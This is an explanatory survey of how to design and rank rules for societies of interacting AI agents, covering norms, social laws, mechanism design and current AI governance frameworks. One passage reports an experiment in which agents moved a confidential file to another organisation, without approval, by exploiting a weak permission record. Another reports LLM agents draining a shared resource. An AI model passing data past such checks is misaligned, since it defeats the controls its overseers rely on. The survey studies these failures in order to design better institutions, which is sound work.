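# Design criteria for regulating societies of interacting software agents

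## Agents, norms, institutions and enforcement

The regulation of agent societies is the part of computer science that studies the rules under which independent programs meet, trade and share resources. An *agent* is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. In recent work it usually runs on a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. If two agents of the same principal get in each other's way, the principal can reconfigure them. Agents of different principals have no common owner, so someone has to write and enforce rules that bind them all. Economists, lawyers and political scientists worked on the same problem among people long before it arose among programs, and the field borrows heavily from them.

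### Four agents and one reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four language-model agents access to a shared, simulated energy reserve. Each agent managed electricity for one user that also generated some power of its own. The user needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) every night, and its daytime surplus could cover 7.25 kWh. For the remaining 2.75 kWh, the agent could draw on the reserve or switch off some flexible demand, and anything still missing came from the utility grid at a higher cost. The researchers told each agent to keep its own user supplied for as long as the run lasted. They warned it that heavy drawing could shrink what the group would have later, but did not ask it to preserve the reserve. The agents could not talk to one another or see what the others took.

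The reserve refilled the way a fish stock does, fastest when half full and not at all when empty. In the harshest setting, it could refill by at most 9.17 kWh a day, against a combined need of 11 kWh. With the reserve in good condition, the agents could have closed that gap by giving up less than half a kilowatt-hour per user each night. Instead, in 29 of 30 runs they drew the reserve down to almost nothing within 24 simulated days. This hurt their own users, who had to fall back on grid power, between 93% and 99% of it in the second half of the run. When the refill rate was set high enough to match demand, the same agents under the same instructions left the reserve in good condition.

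It is hard to find the faulty agent here, because each one asked for power that its user needed, and a safety test of any one agent's replies would have found nothing to correct. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, make the general point that such failures cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so governance should apply to the system. In their example, agents share a fixed daily pool of paid calls to an online service. Every agent uses the service whenever that helps its task, so the pool runs out well before the reset, and light users stall along with heavy ones. It helps little if one principal configures its agents to hold back, because competitors that take more soon get a larger share. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in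 the built environment*, adds that testing agents one by one leaves open who is accountable for a harmful outcome that no single agent chose.

The experiment is limited because all four agents in each run were copies of one model and had no way to negotiate. Asking for more reasoning effort removed most of the shortfall for Google's Gemini model but made no reliable difference for the GPT and Grok models. Better agents may therefore need fewer rules, but designers cannot assume that they will.

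### Social dilemmas and Nash equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard way to describe the trap. Suppose two agents, A and B, share a reserve for a single night. The numbers below are invented. The first number in each cell is the gain to A's principal, and the second is the gain to B's.

| | B holds back | B draws freely |
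|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A draws freely** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by drawing freely whether B holds back (4 against 3) or draws freely (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both draw freely and each principal gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both agents had held back. The bottom-right cell is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. A *social dilemma* is a situation in which self-interested choices lead everyone to a result that they all like less than another available one.

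A reserve that lasts many nights gives agents more reason to hold back than this table suggests, because an agent that drains it tonight goes short next week. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how purely self-interested users would behave. These users sustained the reserve when each round's service counted 5% less than the previous round's, but drained it in the scarce settings when the discount was 10%. The language-model agents' results looked much like those at the 10% discount. The agents may have planned too little or misunderstood how the reserve refills, and we can't tell which from the experiment. Selfishness alone doesn't explain the results, since patient selfish players would have done better. Rules for such agents have to cope with poor foresight as well as conflicting interests.

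A designer can change the game in the table by adding a rule. The rule can remove the option "draws freely", which leaves only the top-left cell, or keep the option and always impose a fine of, say, 2 for using it. With the fine, drawing freely yields 2 instead of 4 when the other agent holds back, and 0 instead of 2 when it does not, so holding back becomes the better choice in both cases. Economists call this *mechanism design*, which means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a desired result.

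### Norms and the two ways to enforce them

A *norm* is a rule about what agents must, may or must not do in stated conditions. In Villata's collection *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), Fornara and Balke-Visser list the parts of a norm written for machines to apply: its type (obligation, permission or prohibition), the agents it addresses, the conditions that switch it on and off, its content, and the penalty or reward attached. For the energy reserve, one norm might forbid any registered user from drawing more than 2.29 kWh in a night, a quarter of the best daily refill. A user who drew more would lose the next night's share.

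*Enforcement* is everything done to make norms hold, and it takes two forms. *Regimentation* means building the system so that a forbidden action cannot take effect, as when the meter stops at 2.29 kWh. In the same collection, Alechina, Logan and Dastani describe several ways to do this. A designer can build the norm into the agent's decision-making, or leave the agent unchanged and have the surrounding system ignore the forbidden action or undo its effects. *Sanctioning* leaves the forbidden action possible, then detects and penalises it, so the power keeps flowing but the user loses the next day's share. Some authors, including Ghoroghi, use "enforcement" only for sanctioning.

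Regimentation removes an agent's discretion, even in the rare case where breaking the rule would be sensible, such as an overdraw to keep medical equipment running. Sanctioning preserves that discretion but works only if someone detects the violation. Speeding fines, for example, require police or cameras to observe speed. Regimentation is also limited in physical systems. As Ghoroghi points out, a building's control system can refuse a command that would overheat a room, but it cannot rule out overheating. The weather can push the temperature past the limit even when every command complies with the rules.

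A regimented rule can also be the wrong rule. The simulated reserve had a regimented rule from the start. When requests exceeded what was left, the system cut every request by the same proportion, and no agent could avoid the cut. This shared out the shortage evenly but did nothing to prevent it, because the rule applied only once the reserve was nearly gone.

### Rules that create facts

The norms so far are *regulative*, meaning they govern conduct that could happen without them. Agents can drain a reserve with or without a rule about it. Other rules, called *constitutive*, create the things they describe. The philosopher John Searle gave these rules the general form "X counts as Y in context C". A raised hand counts as a bid in an auction room, and the highest bid counts as a commitment to pay. Between programs, a signed bid counts as an offer. Bids, offers, ownership and debts are *institutional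 facts*, which exist only because a group has rules that recognise them.

An agent can break a regulative norm, but if it fails to meet a constitutive one, its action has no institutional effect. Fornara and Balke-Visser, in Villata, explain that a message counts as a bid only if its sender has the institutional power to make one, for instance because it has registered for the auction. An unregistered agent that sends the same message has not bid. Regulative norms build on such facts, since "the winner must pay within a day" can't be applied until some rule determines who has won.

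Agents from different firms may not share the same constitutive rules. Reid and colleagues note that a data field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things on each side of an exchange, so the transaction can go wrong even though each agent acts correctly under its own definitions.

An experiment in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) shows what can happen when a system keeps a bad record of such facts. An agent at one organisation, Alpha, held a confidential file that it was not allowed to pass to a specialist at another organisation, Beta, without approval. Relabelling or reformatting the file did not count as approval. In one version, the software that checked transfers relied on a local record, which an ordinary change of format could switch to "allowed". Agents sent the file across in 22 of the 96 trials where this was possible.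 In matched trials, the software checked the original permission instead and let no transfers through. Both versions had the same prohibition and the same power to block transfers, and differed only in the record of what counted as permission.

An *institution*, in the technical sense, is a set of norms together with the roles, records and procedures used to apply and change them. Fornara and Balke-Visser follow the economist Douglass North in separating institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations, which are the teams playing it. In an auction, the rulebook, register of bidders and dispute procedure make up the institution, while the firms that bid are organisations.

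### Open societies

Rules are easiest to apply where one organisation owns every agent. Reid and colleagues contrast this case with two harder ones. In a *federated* setting, several organisations deploy agents under an agreed framework, such as the terms of a marketplace. In an *open* environment, agents interact with unknown parties over public infrastructure, and no central authority governs them.

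Researchers use *open society* (or open multi-agent system) somewhat more broadly, for any population of agents that join and leave, come from different builders, and do not let others inspect their workings. A marketplace with an operator and a rulebook can still be open in this sense. Its designer cannot assume that the agents share a goal or will always follow the norms.

In an open system, the designer cannot build norms into the agents' decision-making, because other people wrote the agents. The designer can regulate only what passes through the shared system: messages, payments, requests and commands. Penalties are also weaker, because the principal of a penalised agent may be able to replace it with another under a new name. A reputation system is therefore of little use without lasting identities. Agents with different principals may also be less varied than they look. If many principals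 rent the same commercial model, a single flaw can cause all their agents to make the same mistake on the same day.

### From social laws to language models

The idea that rules could coordinate programs took shape in the early 1990s. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed *social laws*, restrictions that a designer works out in advance to keep agents from colliding while leaving each free to act within them. Rosenschein and Zlotkin titled their 1994 book on automated negotiation *Rules of Encounter* because they saw the rules, rather than the negotiators, as the thing to design.

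In the 2000s researchers built *electronic institutions*, software that admits agents into defined roles and applies the norms of each role. The wider field of *normative multi-agent systems* treated norms as explicit data, so agents could reason about them and designers could change them without rewriting the agents. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had shown in 1990 that communities can maintain shared resources for generations through monitoring, graduated penalties and a say in the rules, and in 2012 Pitt and colleagues turned her principles into formal rules for software.

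Language models have revived this research. A designer in 2005 had to write norms in a formal language that the agents could process. A language-model agent can take them in plain English, though it may not obey them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a public rulebook with automatic penalties for agents in a simulated market, and places it in a line of work that runs from social laws through electronic institutions. Ghoroghi argues that the new work as a whole has been rebuilding parts of the older theory while leaving out the theorems about what no set of rules can achieve.

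Software agents currently make very many tiny purchases but do not negotiate much. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis for x402, a protocol through which programs pay for online services without a person approving each purchase. On one blockchain, the cumulative number of payments rose from roughly 1,500 in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of them were for less than ten cents, and the agents mostly buy data, computing power and software tools. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa sees promise in purchases between businesses, but that AI-driven commerce remains low. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Designers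 therefore have some time to settle the rules before the stakes rise.

### Choosing between rule systems

Several different institutions could have kept the energy reserve from running dry, including these four: an equal nightly cap, set low enough; an auction of each day's refill; a ban on drawing whenever the store falls below half; and a priority list that hands out no more than the day's refill and serves homes with medical equipment first. In the experiment all four users had identical needs, so few people would have objected to the equal cap. Real principals differ, and the cap can leave power with a user who barely needs it. The auction would probably do better on *efficiency*, meaning how much total benefit the principals get compared with the most they could get, but it could leave the poorest user in the dark. The ban serves *safety*, which means keeping the system out of states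 named in advance as unacceptable, but it may deny people power they could have used without harm. The priority list expresses a *moral value*, a standard such as fairness, liberty or privacy by which people judge outcomes or treatment right or wrong, but it requires somebody to find out who is ill. To choose among these institutions, a designer needs criteria and an order of priority among them.

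## Ways to rank efficiency, safety and moral values

Calling safety, efficiency or fairness "primary" can refer to at least five forms of ranking: a sole objective, a hard limit, strict priority, a floor followed by optimisation, or a weighted sum. For example, one designer may mean that nothing but safety counts, while another may mean that a rule must pass a safety test before its benefits are considered. Each form requires different information from the designer and often leads to different rules.

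Designers have to rank their criteria because sometimes no rule is best in every respect. Ghoroghi cites a theorem that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 about one buyer and one seller, each of whom privately knows what a good is worth to them. In general, no trading rule can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the good more, that neither expects to lose by taking part, and that no outsider has to subsidise the deal. The designer must give up one of these properties, and so has to rank them.

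### An invented example: the server pool

Suppose five firms share a pool of servers, and each firm's agent requests computing time. The pool's operator is considering three rules. Rule A auctions all the capacity, rule B gives every firm an equal share, and rule C guarantees each firm a minimum and auctions the rest. All the numbers are invented. Total value is what the five firms together gain in a month without a crash, measured in points. Overload risk is the chance that the pool crashes during the month.

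| Rule | Total value | Overload risk | Gain of the worst-off firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: auction | 100 | 4% | 5 |
| B: equal shares | 80 | 1% | 15 |
| C: auction with a guaranteed minimum | 90 | 2% | 12 |

The auction creates the most value because capacity goes to the firms that profit most from it. However, these firms tend to want the same busy hours, and the smallest firm gets little. Equal shares are safe and even but leave some servers idle. Rule C comes second on all three criteria.

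### Five meanings of "primary"

If efficiency is the *sole objective*, the operator picks A. This is the easiest ranking to apply, because the designer measures one quantity and needs no thresholds. Anything else matters only through its effect on that quantity. Safety works badly as a sole objective because the safest rule would be to close the pool, since a pool that is switched off can't crash.

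A *hard limit* excludes every rule that exceeds a threshold, whatever its benefits, and the designer uses another criterion to choose among the rest. With a limit of 2% on overload risk, A is excluded, and C ranks above B on efficiency. The designer has to estimate the risk under each rule and set the threshold, but doesn't have to decide how many points a crash is worth. The drawback is that a tiny change in estimated risk can change which rule is chosen. Rule C is exactly at the limit, so if a better estimate put its risk at 2.1%, the operator would have to switch to B and lose 10 points of value.

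Under *strict priority*, the operator chooses the rule that scores best on the first criterion and uses the next criterion only to break ties. Economists call this a lexicographic ordering, because a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. If the worst-off firm has strict priority, B wins with 15 points against 12, and would still win with 12.01. Exact ties are rare on a fine scale, so the lower criteria seldom affect the choice, and a small measurement error in the first criterion can override a large difference in the second. Strict priority never selects C, whichever of the three criteria comes first.

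A *floor followed by optimisation* guarantees everyone a minimum of something good and then maximises another criterion. With a floor of 10 points for the worst-off firm, A fails and C beats B on total value. The arithmetic is the same as for a hard limit, but a floor can require more of the operator. Closing the pool would satisfy any limit on crashes, but it would breach the floor by leaving every firm with nothing. The operator also has to know how much each firm gains, and firms may prefer to keep that private.

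A *weighted sum* multiplies each criterion by a weight and adds up the results, so a rule can make up for a poor result on one criterion with a good result on another. Suppose the operator scores each rule by its total value plus *w* times the worst-off firm's gain:

- A scores 100 + 5*w*
- B scores 80 + 15*w*
- C scores 90 + 12*w*

Rules A and C tie when 7*w* = 10, or *w* is about 1.43, and C and B tie when 3*w* = 10, or *w* is about 3.33. Rule A ranks first below 1.43, C between the two values, and B above 3.33. The total already includes the worst-off firm's gain, so a weight of 2 makes each point of that gain count three times.

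The weighted form requires the most from the designer, who must put every criterion on a common scale and set how much of one is worth how much of another. Strictly speaking, it has no primary criterion, because none is applied before the others. A designer who calls fairness primary but gives the worst-off firm a weight of 1 will end up with the plain auction.

### A weighted sum with a budget

In practice designers combine the forms. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, put a weighted sum inside a hard limit. Their method starts from a list of candidate norms, some of which conflict or overlap. Software then searches for the compatible set with the highest score whose cost *C* stays within a budget *b*:

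score = *w*₁ × *R*/*R*max + *w*₂ × (1 − *C*/*b*) + *w*₃ × *V*/*V*max

*R* measures how much of the candidate list the chosen norms represent, given that a general norm can represent the specific ones it covers. *V* measures how strongly the chosen norms support the society's moral values. Dividing by *R*max and *V*max, the reference totals for the whole list, brings the terms to a similar scale. The regulating authority chooses the three weights, which add up to 1.

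The example in the paper is border control at an airport. The authority can let all passengers cross freely, register every passport (cost 2), make everyone fill in a form (cost 5), or require the form only from locals or only from visitors (cost 2 each). In one run, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues left out moral values, weighted representation and cost equally, and gave free crossing a cost of 6 for the trouble it might cause with neighbouring countries. With a budget of 5, the solver chose the form for only one group of passengers, although the budget would have covered the form for everyone. With a budget of 10, it chose the form for everyone.

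The formula divides cost by the budget, so a larger budget makes each unit of cost count for less. The budget, which was meant as a limit, therefore also affected how heavily cost was weighted. An authority that raised it only to have some slack could end up with a different policy.

For moral values, the authority supplies only an order of preference, and the method turns it into numbers. Each value scores one more than the sum of all the values below it, so the lowest scores 1, the next 2 and the next 4. Any value therefore outweighs all the lower ones combined when each is counted once. But the scores also add up across norms, so three norms that each support the lowest value score 3 and beat a single norm that supports the value above it. Someone who wanted strict priority would not get it, because enough norms supporting a lower value can outweigh one supporting a higher value.

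### Limits and weights are value choices

A limit on overload risk involves moral questions, even though it can look purely technical. In the server pool, for example, any rule can rank first under any approach in the table below, depending on a number that the operator has to choose or estimate.

| Number to settle | A wins | C wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk allowed, then efficiency | 4% or more | 2% to just under 4% | 1% to just under 2% |
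| Lowest gain allowed, then efficiency | up to 5 | above 5, up to 12 | above 12, up to 15 |
| Weight on the worst-off firm | below 1.43 | 1.43 to 3.33 | above 3.33 |
| Points lost in a crash | below 500 | 500 to 1,000 | above 1,000 |

The last row treats safety as part of a weighted sum. If a crash costs *L* points, rule A is worth 100 − 0.04*L* on average, C is worth 90 − 0.02*L*, and B is worth 80 − 0.01*L*. A and C tie at 500 points, C and B at 1,000. An operator who picks C because of a 2% limit is therefore behaving as if a crash cost somewhere between 500 and 1,000 points, which is at least five times what all the firms gain in a month under the auction. The operator may never have thought of the limit in that way. Engineers can estimate how likely a crash is under each rule, but no measurement will tell them what chance of a crash is acceptable. (Who is entitled to decide that is a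 separate problem.)

Limits can also be too strict for any available rule. If the operator allows at most a 0.5% risk, or demands at least 20 points for every firm, none of the three rules qualifies. A designer who uses limits or floors should decide in advance what to do in that case, such as closing the pool, relaxing the threshold or finding a fourth rule.

A designer could replace the floor in the example with a suitable weight, but in general a weighted sum can miss a compromise that a floor would select. Suppose rule C produced a total of 85 instead of 90. A floor of 10 would still select it, because 85 exceeds the 80 points of equal shares, but no weight on the worst-off firm would. At a weight of 2, A and B both score 110 and C scores 109. A's lead over C grows at lower weights, and B's grows at higher ones.

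Floors are therefore useful when people disagree about what should come first. In the original example, an engineer who worries about crashes limits the risk to 2% and chooses C. A representative of the small firms insists on at least 10 points for everyone and also chooses C. They can adopt C without agreeing on whether safety matters more than fairness. But their agreement depends on which rules are available. If someone proposed a rule D with a total of 95, a risk of 2% and 8 points for the worst-off firm, the engineer would switch to D and the representative would stay with C. They could agree on C again by requiring both the limit and the floor, because only B and C meet both and C has the higher total.

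### How current laws and codes rank the criteria

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 protects health, safety and fundamental rights without ranking them. Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so the Act gives moral values the same standing as safety. Its first article also lists support for innovation and a working single market as aims.

The EU AI Act uses two kinds of hard limit. Article 5 bans some practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and a company can't defend a banned practice by pointing to its benefits. Some bans have exceptions. Under strict conditions, for example, police may use live facial recognition to search for a missing person. The second kind of limit applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. Article 9 requires the provider to identify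 foreseeable risks and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk must be one the provider judges acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical threshold. It largely leaves efficiency to the market, where buyers choose among the systems that meet these limits.

Singapore's approach involves more weighing. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version in January as guidance for organisations. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Under the revised version, the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should weigh the benefits of each proposed use against the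 likelihood and severity of harm. After adding safeguards, they decide whether they can tolerate the remaining risk.

The framework lists biased or unfair actions as one of five types of harm, alongside erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Because it treats unfairness as one risk among several, an organisation that follows it may trade fairness against benefits in ways that a minimum standard of fairness would not allow.

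In a stricter case study from the framework, Dayos, an office automation company, built an agent to handle its internal IT support requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the riskiest 10%, which include changes to security settings. The new system saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but cost was not among the three criteria that determined what the agent may do, so in effect Dayos set hard limits first and looked for savings within them.

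Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which the company published for public consultation in September 2026, comes closest to strict priority. According to THE Journal (2026), in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must leave even a valuable task unfinished if the only way to complete it is to evade a restriction. The ranking has not yet shaped a model. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond.

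Human control is mainly a safety criterion here, since the aim is to avoid a state in which nobody can stop the system. Ranking it first does not help the operator of the server pool choose a rule, because each of the five firms could have complete control of its own agent under the auction, equal shares or the mixed rule. The firms want different things, and the principle that agents should obey people does not resolve disagreements between those people.

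The Singapore framework treats human control partly as a burden. IMDA warns that continuously overseeing everything agents do becomes impractical at scale, and that people who approve too many requests stop checking them properly. It recommends human approval at selected points, such as before a payment or a permanent deletion. This recommendation is compatible with Microsoft's ranking if "control" means a person can always intervene. If it means a person reviews each step, an organisation that followed the ranking would lose much of the benefit of using agents.

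### Harm from several compliant agents

The four agents that drained the simulated energy reserve, each doing what its user needed, are a useful test for these documents.

The EU's Act mostly places duties on the provider or user of a particular system, but it also covers some interactions between systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand errors that arise from their interaction with other systems, and Article 72 requires providers to include such interaction, where relevant, when they monitor a product after its release. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, an authority can order the company responsible for it to remove the risk. With a shared reserve, the authority would have to decide which of several equally compliant systems to correct, and the Act has no rule for dividing the burden. Household agents that only buy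 power would probably not count as high-risk.

The Act also uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models. This could cover a flaw in a model that many agents share, but it is a poor fit for collective harm that arises when every model works as intended and the agents together demand more of a resource than is available.

Singapore's framework is more explicit about collective harm. The May 2026 version added a section on multi-agent risks, with collusion between pricing agents as one example. Agents from different companies could watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to. IMDA also warns that group behaviour becomes harder to test when some agents belong to other organisations.

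The framework's advice to each deploying organisation covers that organisation's own agents and contracts. A retailer can follow all of it, find that its pricing agent carries a tolerable risk, and still take part in a market where customers pay too much. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of the framework's case studies, confines the agents built into its suppliers' software to that software by default. Preventing contact in this way avoids some failures and is sensible for a company's internal systems, but it doesn't help a marketplace, where agents have to deal with unfamiliar agents.

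Microsoft's draft is narrower. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the draft sets boundaries for the company's in-house models, so it does not bind agents that run on other models. Even if all five firms in the server pool used Microsoft's models, every agent could follow its firm's instructions and accept shutdown on request while their combined demand crashed the servers.

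Ghoroghi proposes rules with a different scope, for buildings and cities. They would bind every agent admitted to the system, whoever built it, and machinery separate from the agents would enforce them. If that machinery checks each command separately, a series of acceptable commands can still exhaust the building's spare electrical capacity. Each permitted command to heat a flat leaves less for the next request, so agents gain by asking early. The system therefore also needs a rule for dividing the spare capacity. Similarly, the 2% limit in the server pool applies to the combined demand of all five agents, so someone has to divide it into an allowance for each.

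## Designing rules for efficiency and safety

Turning a limit on a whole system into rules for each agent is an old problem in robotics, where the shared resource is floor space and the state to avoid is a collision. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. A single programmer could plan every movement instead, but would have to revise the plan whenever a robot arrived or left. The robots could also negotiate whenever their paths crossed, but in a busy building they might have to do so at every step. A rule that every robot keeps to the right prevents head-on collisions without negotiation, and each programmer still decides where their robot goes.

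### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz describe an agent by its possible *states*, such as a robot's position and heading, and its possible *actions*. A *social law* is a list of prohibitions, each of which forbids all agents to take a certain action under certain conditions. The result of an action depends partly on what other agents do. For example, a robot that turns into a corridor may meet another robot there. Prohibitions make results more predictable, because each agent can rule out whatever the law forbids the others to do.

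The designer then marks some states as *focal*, meaning that an agent may need to get from any one of them to any other. A law is *useful* if the agent always has a lawful plan for doing so that works whatever the other agents lawfully do. A law can fail this test by forbidding too little, so that other agents get in the way, or by forbidding so much that no plan remains.

In their main example, robots move on a square grid of *n* rows and *n* columns, one cell per time step, and two robots in the same cell count as a collision. If the robots cannot sense one another, the law can require them all to follow a fixed loop that passes through every cell. They move in step, so they never collide, and each reaches any target within *n*² steps. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, however, a robot could need almost a million steps to reach the cell just behind it.

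Robots that can sense their immediate neighbours can follow a better law, which lays one-way streets over the grid. Alternate rows run right and left, alternate columns run down and up, and whichever robot reaches a junction first goes first. Within the blocks between streets, robots follow a set route. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n*. A trip of 1,000 steps on the large grid therefore takes up to about 3,000. Each robot can still plan the order of its errands. Most of the delay is a long wait inside the destination block, which saves energy by avoiding repeated stops and starts. If restarting takes only 1.5 times as long as an ordinary step, the designer can drop the wait, and trips take about 1.5 times as long as on an empty grid.

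Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote these traffic laws by hand, and they proved that finding a useful law automatically from a description of the agents is *NP-complete*. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and the search time can grow exponentially with the number of states. The problem is hard because prohibitions interact. In the proof, an action moves an agent forward only if the law forbids the opposite action, so choosing a law is like satisfying many linked logical constraints at once. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, show that the problem remains NP-complete when the conditions a law must meet can also refer to what groups of agents can bring about.

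The designer has to solve this problem only once, before the system starts, so its difficulty is less of an obstacle. The search is also fast in some cases, for instance when an agent's state splits into separate components, such as position, heading and arm, and only a few laws affect each one.

### The optimal law as an integer program

Many useful laws may exist, with different benefits and costs. In 2010 Thomas Ågotnes and Michael Wooldridge defined the *optimal social law* as the one whose benefits exceed its costs by the most. They expressed the problem of finding it as an *integer linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the variables are whole numbers and every formula is a weighted sum.

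A small invented case shows how this works. Two delivery robots, A and B, often reach a narrow door at the same moment. Each can go or wait, and if both go, they crash. The designer values a guarantee against crashes at 10 points and a usable door, meaning that at least one robot may go, at 6 points. Waiting costs A's principal 3 points and B's principal 4. The program has four variables, each either 0 or 1:

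- *a* is 1 if the law makes A wait
- *b* is 1 if the law makes B wait
- *s* is 1 if no crash is possible
- *u* is 1 if the door is usable

The solver maximises 10*s* + 6*u* − 3*a* − 4*b*, subject to two constraints:

- *s* ≤ *a* + *b*, so a crash is ruled out only if at least one robot waits
- *u* ≤ 2 − *a* − *b*, so the door is usable only if at least one robot may go

| Law | Crash possible | Door usable | Score |
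|---|---|---|---|
| No law | yes | yes | 6 |
| A waits | no | yes | 13 |
| B waits | no | yes | 12 |
| Both wait | no | no | 3 |

The optimal law makes A wait. The program's objective is a weighted sum, so a large enough loss of efficiency can outweigh safety. If waiting took 11 points from each robot, the best score would come from having no law and accepting the crashes. A designer who wants safety as a hard limit can fix *s* at 1 and let the solver choose among the remaining laws.

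Realistic integer programs are much larger. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Wu, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses a variable for every action of every agent in every state. Its constraints trace each objective through the states that can follow, and leave every agent at least one action in each state. An objective can be, for example, that two particular agents together can always keep the door clear. Finding the best law is NP-hard, but designers can use the integer-program solvers that industry already uses on a large scale.

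### Minimal and simple laws

A designer who has no reliable figures for costs and benefits can still compare norms by how much they forbid. *Exploring the Generality of Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alves, Hübner and Marchi, 2023) illustrates how a norm can forbid too little or too much. Three agents stand on a grid of nine points, and each has to reach a destination without entering a point that another agent occupies. If a norm forbids only one of them to enter occupied points, the other two can still cause crashes. If a norm forbids all movement, it prevents crashes but also stops the agents from reaching their destinations. The norm that works forbids every agent to enter an occupied point and allows all other moves.

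Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, propose minimality as a design criterion. They call a useful law *minimal* if no other useful law lifts some of its prohibitions without adding new ones. Their example is a circular track on which vehicles can move one station forward, move one station back or stay put. A law that makes every vehicle always move forward prevents collisions and gets every vehicle to every station, but it forbids more than necessary. Under a minimal law for the same track, a vehicle may not stay put when another is directly behind it, and may reverse only if the two stations behind it are both free. A vehicle therefore has to move forward only when another is directly behind it, which clears the way for that vehicle.

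The extra freedom is valuable because principals' goals may change after the designer has finished. A less restrictive law may also be easier to enforce. But several laws can be minimal, such as "A waits" and "B waits" at the narrow door, and the criterion gives no basis for choosing between them.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's other criterion is *simplicity*. A law is simpler than another if agents have to tell fewer situations apart to obey it. Many countries let drivers overtake on a two-lane road when nothing is coming the other way. A complete ban on overtaking is simpler, and is probably the better law at night for drivers with poor headlamps. On the circular track, a vehicle without sensors can obey "always move forward", but the minimal law requires a vehicle to see what is behind it. Designers may therefore have to accept a more restrictive law than the minimal one unless they trust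 the agents' perception.

Both criteria are hard to apply automatically. Given a useful law, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) to decide whether it would stay useful without one particular prohibition. It is also NP-hard to decide whether there is a useful law of the simplest kind, which permits the same actions in every state.

### Creating an equilibrium

These methods assume that agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when each agent has a different designer, it may be irrational for some agents to follow the law. A rule designer who expects agents to pursue their own goals has to consider how they would behave under the rules. A natural target is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

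Some games have no such equilibrium unless the agents choose at random. Suppose one agent transmits on radio channel 1 or 2, and another picks one of the two to scan. The scanner wants the channels to match, and the transmitter wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would rather switch. If a norm closes channel 2 to the transmitter, the scanner settles on channel 1 and neither can do better by switching.

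Perelli (2019), in *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems*, studies norms that switch off chosen actions at chosen times. A designer who can switch off any action can always create an equilibrium, but the proof does this by leaving each agent only one option at each step. The practical problem is to create an equilibrium when only some actions can be switched off, or when switching off each action uses resources. In one version, the norm runs on a limited energy supply and must build up enough energy for interventions that need a lot of it.

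Perelli's example is a file-sharing network with two agents, each of which wants to keep receiving files from the other. Both agents uploading all the time is an equilibrium, but the simultaneous downloads overload the system, which the designer wants to avoid. A norm that blocks one agent's uploads in odd rounds and the other's in even rounds prevents the overload. But it still allows an equilibrium in which neither agent uploads anything, since neither would receive more by uploading alone. To remove that equilibrium, the designer would also have to prevent agents from skipping their turns to upload.

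The computation is much harder than for ordinary social laws. Finding a norm that creates at least one acceptable equilibrium is *2EXPTIME-complete*, so the worst-case running time grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the problem. This is about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. Perelli's method for making every equilibrium acceptable can take even longer, because its time bound has one more exponential. Fully automatic design is therefore realistic only for small systems or special cases.

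### Rules written while the system runs

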